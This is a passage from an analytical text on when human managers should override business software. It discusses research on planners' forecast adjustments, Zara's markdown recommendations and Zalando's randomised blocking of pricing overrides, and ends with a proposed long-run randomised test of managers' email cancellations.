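Much research on forecasting nevertheless judges overrides by their accuracy. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examines companies where software forecasts the demand for each product and planners then adjust the forecasts. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes about 66,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Planners changed 61% to 92% of the forecasts at the manufacturers, but only 8% to 14% at the retailer.

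The researchers could compare the software's forecast and the planner's forecast with actual sales in each case without randomising anything, because changing a forecast usually has little effect on what customers want. An exception is a forecast so low that the shop runs out of stock. The same comparison doesn't work for emails or discounts, because the override itself changes what the customer does.

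An adjusted forecast is more accurate only if sales end up on its side of the halfway point between the two forecasts:

halfway point = (software's forecast + adjusted forecast) ÷ 2

The manufacturers' planners made an average increase of 57.5% when they raised a forecast and an average cut of 21.7% when they lowered one. Raising a forecast of 100 to 157.5 makes it more accurate only if sales exceed about 129, while cutting it to 78.3 makes it more accurate if sales are below about 89. A few very large changes pull up both averages, but the median increase (20%) was also larger than the median cut (14%).

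Fildes and colleagues found that increases to forecasts were much less likely than cuts to improve accuracy, and were more often in the wrong direction. They attributed this to a general bias towards optimism. Office politics may contribute. The book chapter *Judgmental Interventions* explains that a forecast of falling sales can displease senior managers or lead to a smaller budget, so a planner may find it safer to raise the figure and hope everyone forgets it. A planner who cuts a forecast despite this pressure probably has a good reason.

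Small changes also did little good. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites the 2009 study as evidence that departing from a recommendation helps only when the change is large. Raising a forecast from 100 to 103 can't reduce the error by more than 3, whereas a planner who knows about a coming promotion can correct a much larger error. People also make small changes without new information. Fildes and Goodwin mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt one. If that error was due to chance, correcting for it makes the next forecast worse.

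The size of a change matters mainly as a sign that the planner knows something specific, so planners shouldn't make bigger changes for their own sake. A large increase based on optimism does more damage than a small one. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited such adjustments. Showing people the cost may not stop them. Fildes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants kept making harmful changes even though a display showed that they were losing money by doing so.

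### Old habits at Zara

Managers at the fashion chain Zara kept following an old pricing rule after the company gave them software with a different aim. The software recommends the weekly price cuts that should bring in the most revenue during end-of-season sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that a pilot in two countries in 2008 raised sale revenue by 5.8%. But in the winter sale of 2010, managers followed only 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

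The software's median recommendation was no further cut that week, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. Under the old rule, managers had lowered prices whenever they expected to have stock left at the end of the sale. This can reduce revenue: a shop with 100 coats takes €3,500 if it sells 70 at €50, but €3,000 if it sells all 100 at €30. Managers were more likely to override the software when a product was selling slowly, which suggests that they were still trying to sell all their stock.

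Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, which was also the software's objective, so they had a financial reason to follow the software if they trusted it. This incentive wasn't enough to change the habit, and it gave them no reason to correct for what the objective leaves out. A manager whose bonus depends on this season's revenue gains nothing from holding back a discount that would teach customers to wait for the next sale.

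Zara tried to persuade managers to follow more of the recommendations by changing what they saw on screen. Displaying their revenue performance had no clear effect. A year later, Zara added each manager's own figure from the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. Revenue performance also improved over the period, but Zara made the changes in every country at the same time, so their contribution can't be measured.

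Some overrides come from distrust of software in general. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research in which people accepted an algorithm more readily when they could make small changes to its output. A firm might therefore tolerate small, useless changes if they make managers more willing to accept the rest of a recommendation.

### Zalando's blocked discounts

The online fashion retailer Zalando ran two randomised tests of price overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, explain that software sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Category managers, who specialise in a type of clothing, can replace the software's discount with a larger one. The managers' discounts covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

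Managers may spot a fashion trend before it appears in the data. But they have thousands of products to look after, and they set the same discount in every country, even where customers would have paid more. In interviews, some said they distrusted the software because they couldn't see how it worked.

Zalando rated each override by comparing the profit margin its software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at the software's own price. The first test covered only the lower-rated half of overrides, on about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the overrides on a random selection of these products without telling the category managers. The second test ran for 13 days in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of rating. The table shows how blocking affected products that managers had tried to discount.

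| Overrides blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test: lower-rated half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second test: all | +14% | −38% | −13%, not significant |
| Second test: lower-rated half | +14% | −21% | +11%, not significant |
| Second test: higher-rated half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure is less dramatic than it looks because Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss the products would otherwise have made. Some would have made a loss. On that measure, turning a €100 loss into a €137 profit counts as a 237% rise.

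The last row is the best evidence here that overrides can help, since blocking the higher-rated ones cut profit by about a third. Zalando's own software predicted good results from prices it hadn't chosen. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the software has safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, that managers could exceed. If so, Zalando might get part of this benefit by loosening the limits in some cases.

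Huelden and colleagues suggest letting managers override prices but blocking overrides that get a poor rating. A company could also automate the managers' own judgement. Huelden and colleagues describe an experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer in which software learned how a company's salespeople had set prices and then recommended prices to them, which raised profits. The salespeople's usual approach evidently had value, though they may not have applied it consistently.

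### Overrides meant for the long run

None of these experiments tests a manager who gives up sales now to keep customers later. They measure overrides by the accuracy of the next forecast, the profit from stock, or a few weeks of sales. An override made for the long run can look like a mistake on all of these measures.

In the earlier email example, software that counts weekly revenue sends each subscriber three emails a week, because three earn 12 cents and one earns 5 cents. Suppose a manager overrides it and sends one. The table shows the results of that decision after two weeks and over the whole time people stay subscribed. It uses two possible rates at which subscribers leave when they get three emails, and keeps the rate for one email at 0.2% a week.

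| Share who leave each week with three emails | Effect of the override on revenue after two weeks | Effect on lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −58% | +$13 per subscriber |
| 0.4% | −58% | −$5 per subscriber |

The override is right in the first case and wrong in the second, but two weeks of revenue look the same in both. A short study would therefore undervalue the good decision. The manager who made the bad one could also claim that the benefit was still to come, and nobody could disprove it.

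Short tests can also overstate the benefit of an override. Zalando's managers could only lower prices, and a discount that raises profit for two weeks may bring forward later purchases or teach customers to wait for discounts. The test could instead understate the benefit, because managers often discount to avoid being left with unsold clothes. Blocking their discounts cut sales sharply, and fifteen days is too short to show how cheaply Zalando later had to sell the remaining stock.

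A filter like Zalando's could make this worse if a firm used it on overrides with a long-term purpose. Because it predicts the immediate margin, it would give a poor rating to a manager who cancelled a profitable email campaign so that fewer people would unsubscribe. The firm would then block the kind of correction it most needs from people, because it would be judging their overrides by the same short-term objective they were trying to correct.

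### A fair long-run test

A firm could test such corrections by randomising the right to override. Simply comparing cases that managers changed with cases that they left alone would be misleading, because managers step in when something is unusual. Randomly blocking individual overrides, as Zalando did with products, deals with that problem but doesn't suit a year-long study of customers. Each customer would get some overrides and not others, and the effects would blur together. The firm should instead put each customer in one group for the whole test:

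| Group | What happens when a manager cancels a message |
|---|---|
| Software only | The customer gets the message anyway |
| Override | The customer doesn't get the message |
| Same volume | The customer gets the message, but the software drops the one with its next-lowest score |

The third group is there because cancelling emails also reduces how many customers receive. If customers in the override group stay longer than those in the software-only group, they may just have liked getting fewer emails. If they also stay longer than customers in the third group, the managers must have been good at choosing which emails to cancel.

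Managers should review all customers in the same way, without knowing which group each customer is in. Overrides that prevent serious harm, such as stopping a Mother's Day offer to a bereaved customer, should take effect for everyone, and the firm should leave them out of the comparison.

Managers should record why they made each override and what they expect it to achieve before they see any results. One might write that the customer has an unresolved complaint, and another that the subject line is misleading and will make people unsubscribe by the spring. The firm can then check which kinds of reason turn out to be right. Reasons based on information missing from the data may prove much more reliable than a sense that something looks wrong. Recording the reason first also prevents managers from changing it later to fit the results.

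Recording blocked overrides makes the test much smaller. Suppose managers intervene for 5% of customers, and this raises the share of those customers who stay for a year from 60% to 64%. Averaged over everyone in the group, the gain is only 0.2 percentage points. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

16 × share who stay × share who leave ÷ (difference to detect)²

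Detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points takes 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.002² = 960,000 customers per group. The firm can reduce this number by comparing only customers with an attempted override, since it knows who they are in every group. The difference among them is 4 points, so 2,400 of them per group are enough. They make up 5% of all customers, so each group needs 48,000 customers in total. The firm should follow each customer with an attempted override from the first attempt, because later attempts may depend on whether the first took effect.

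The test should last at least a year, since Facebook's users and Pandora's listeners took about that long to adjust. The firm should count revenue and visits from everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who leave. At the end, it could send all the groups the same messages for a few weeks, as Google did with ads, and compare how many people open them to see whether past overrides had changed people's attention. It should also ask customers whether the messages were useful, because an override can benefit people without leading them to buy more or stay longer.

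The firm should also decide how to pay the managers. If their bonuses depend on this quarter's sales, they may make few long-run corrections, and the firm will learn little from the test about what they could do with different incentives. It could pay a random half of them according to how many customers remain after a year. A firm with 24 managers, like the spare-parts chain, would have only 12 in each half, so several firms would probably have to run the test together to learn whether the change in pay mattered.
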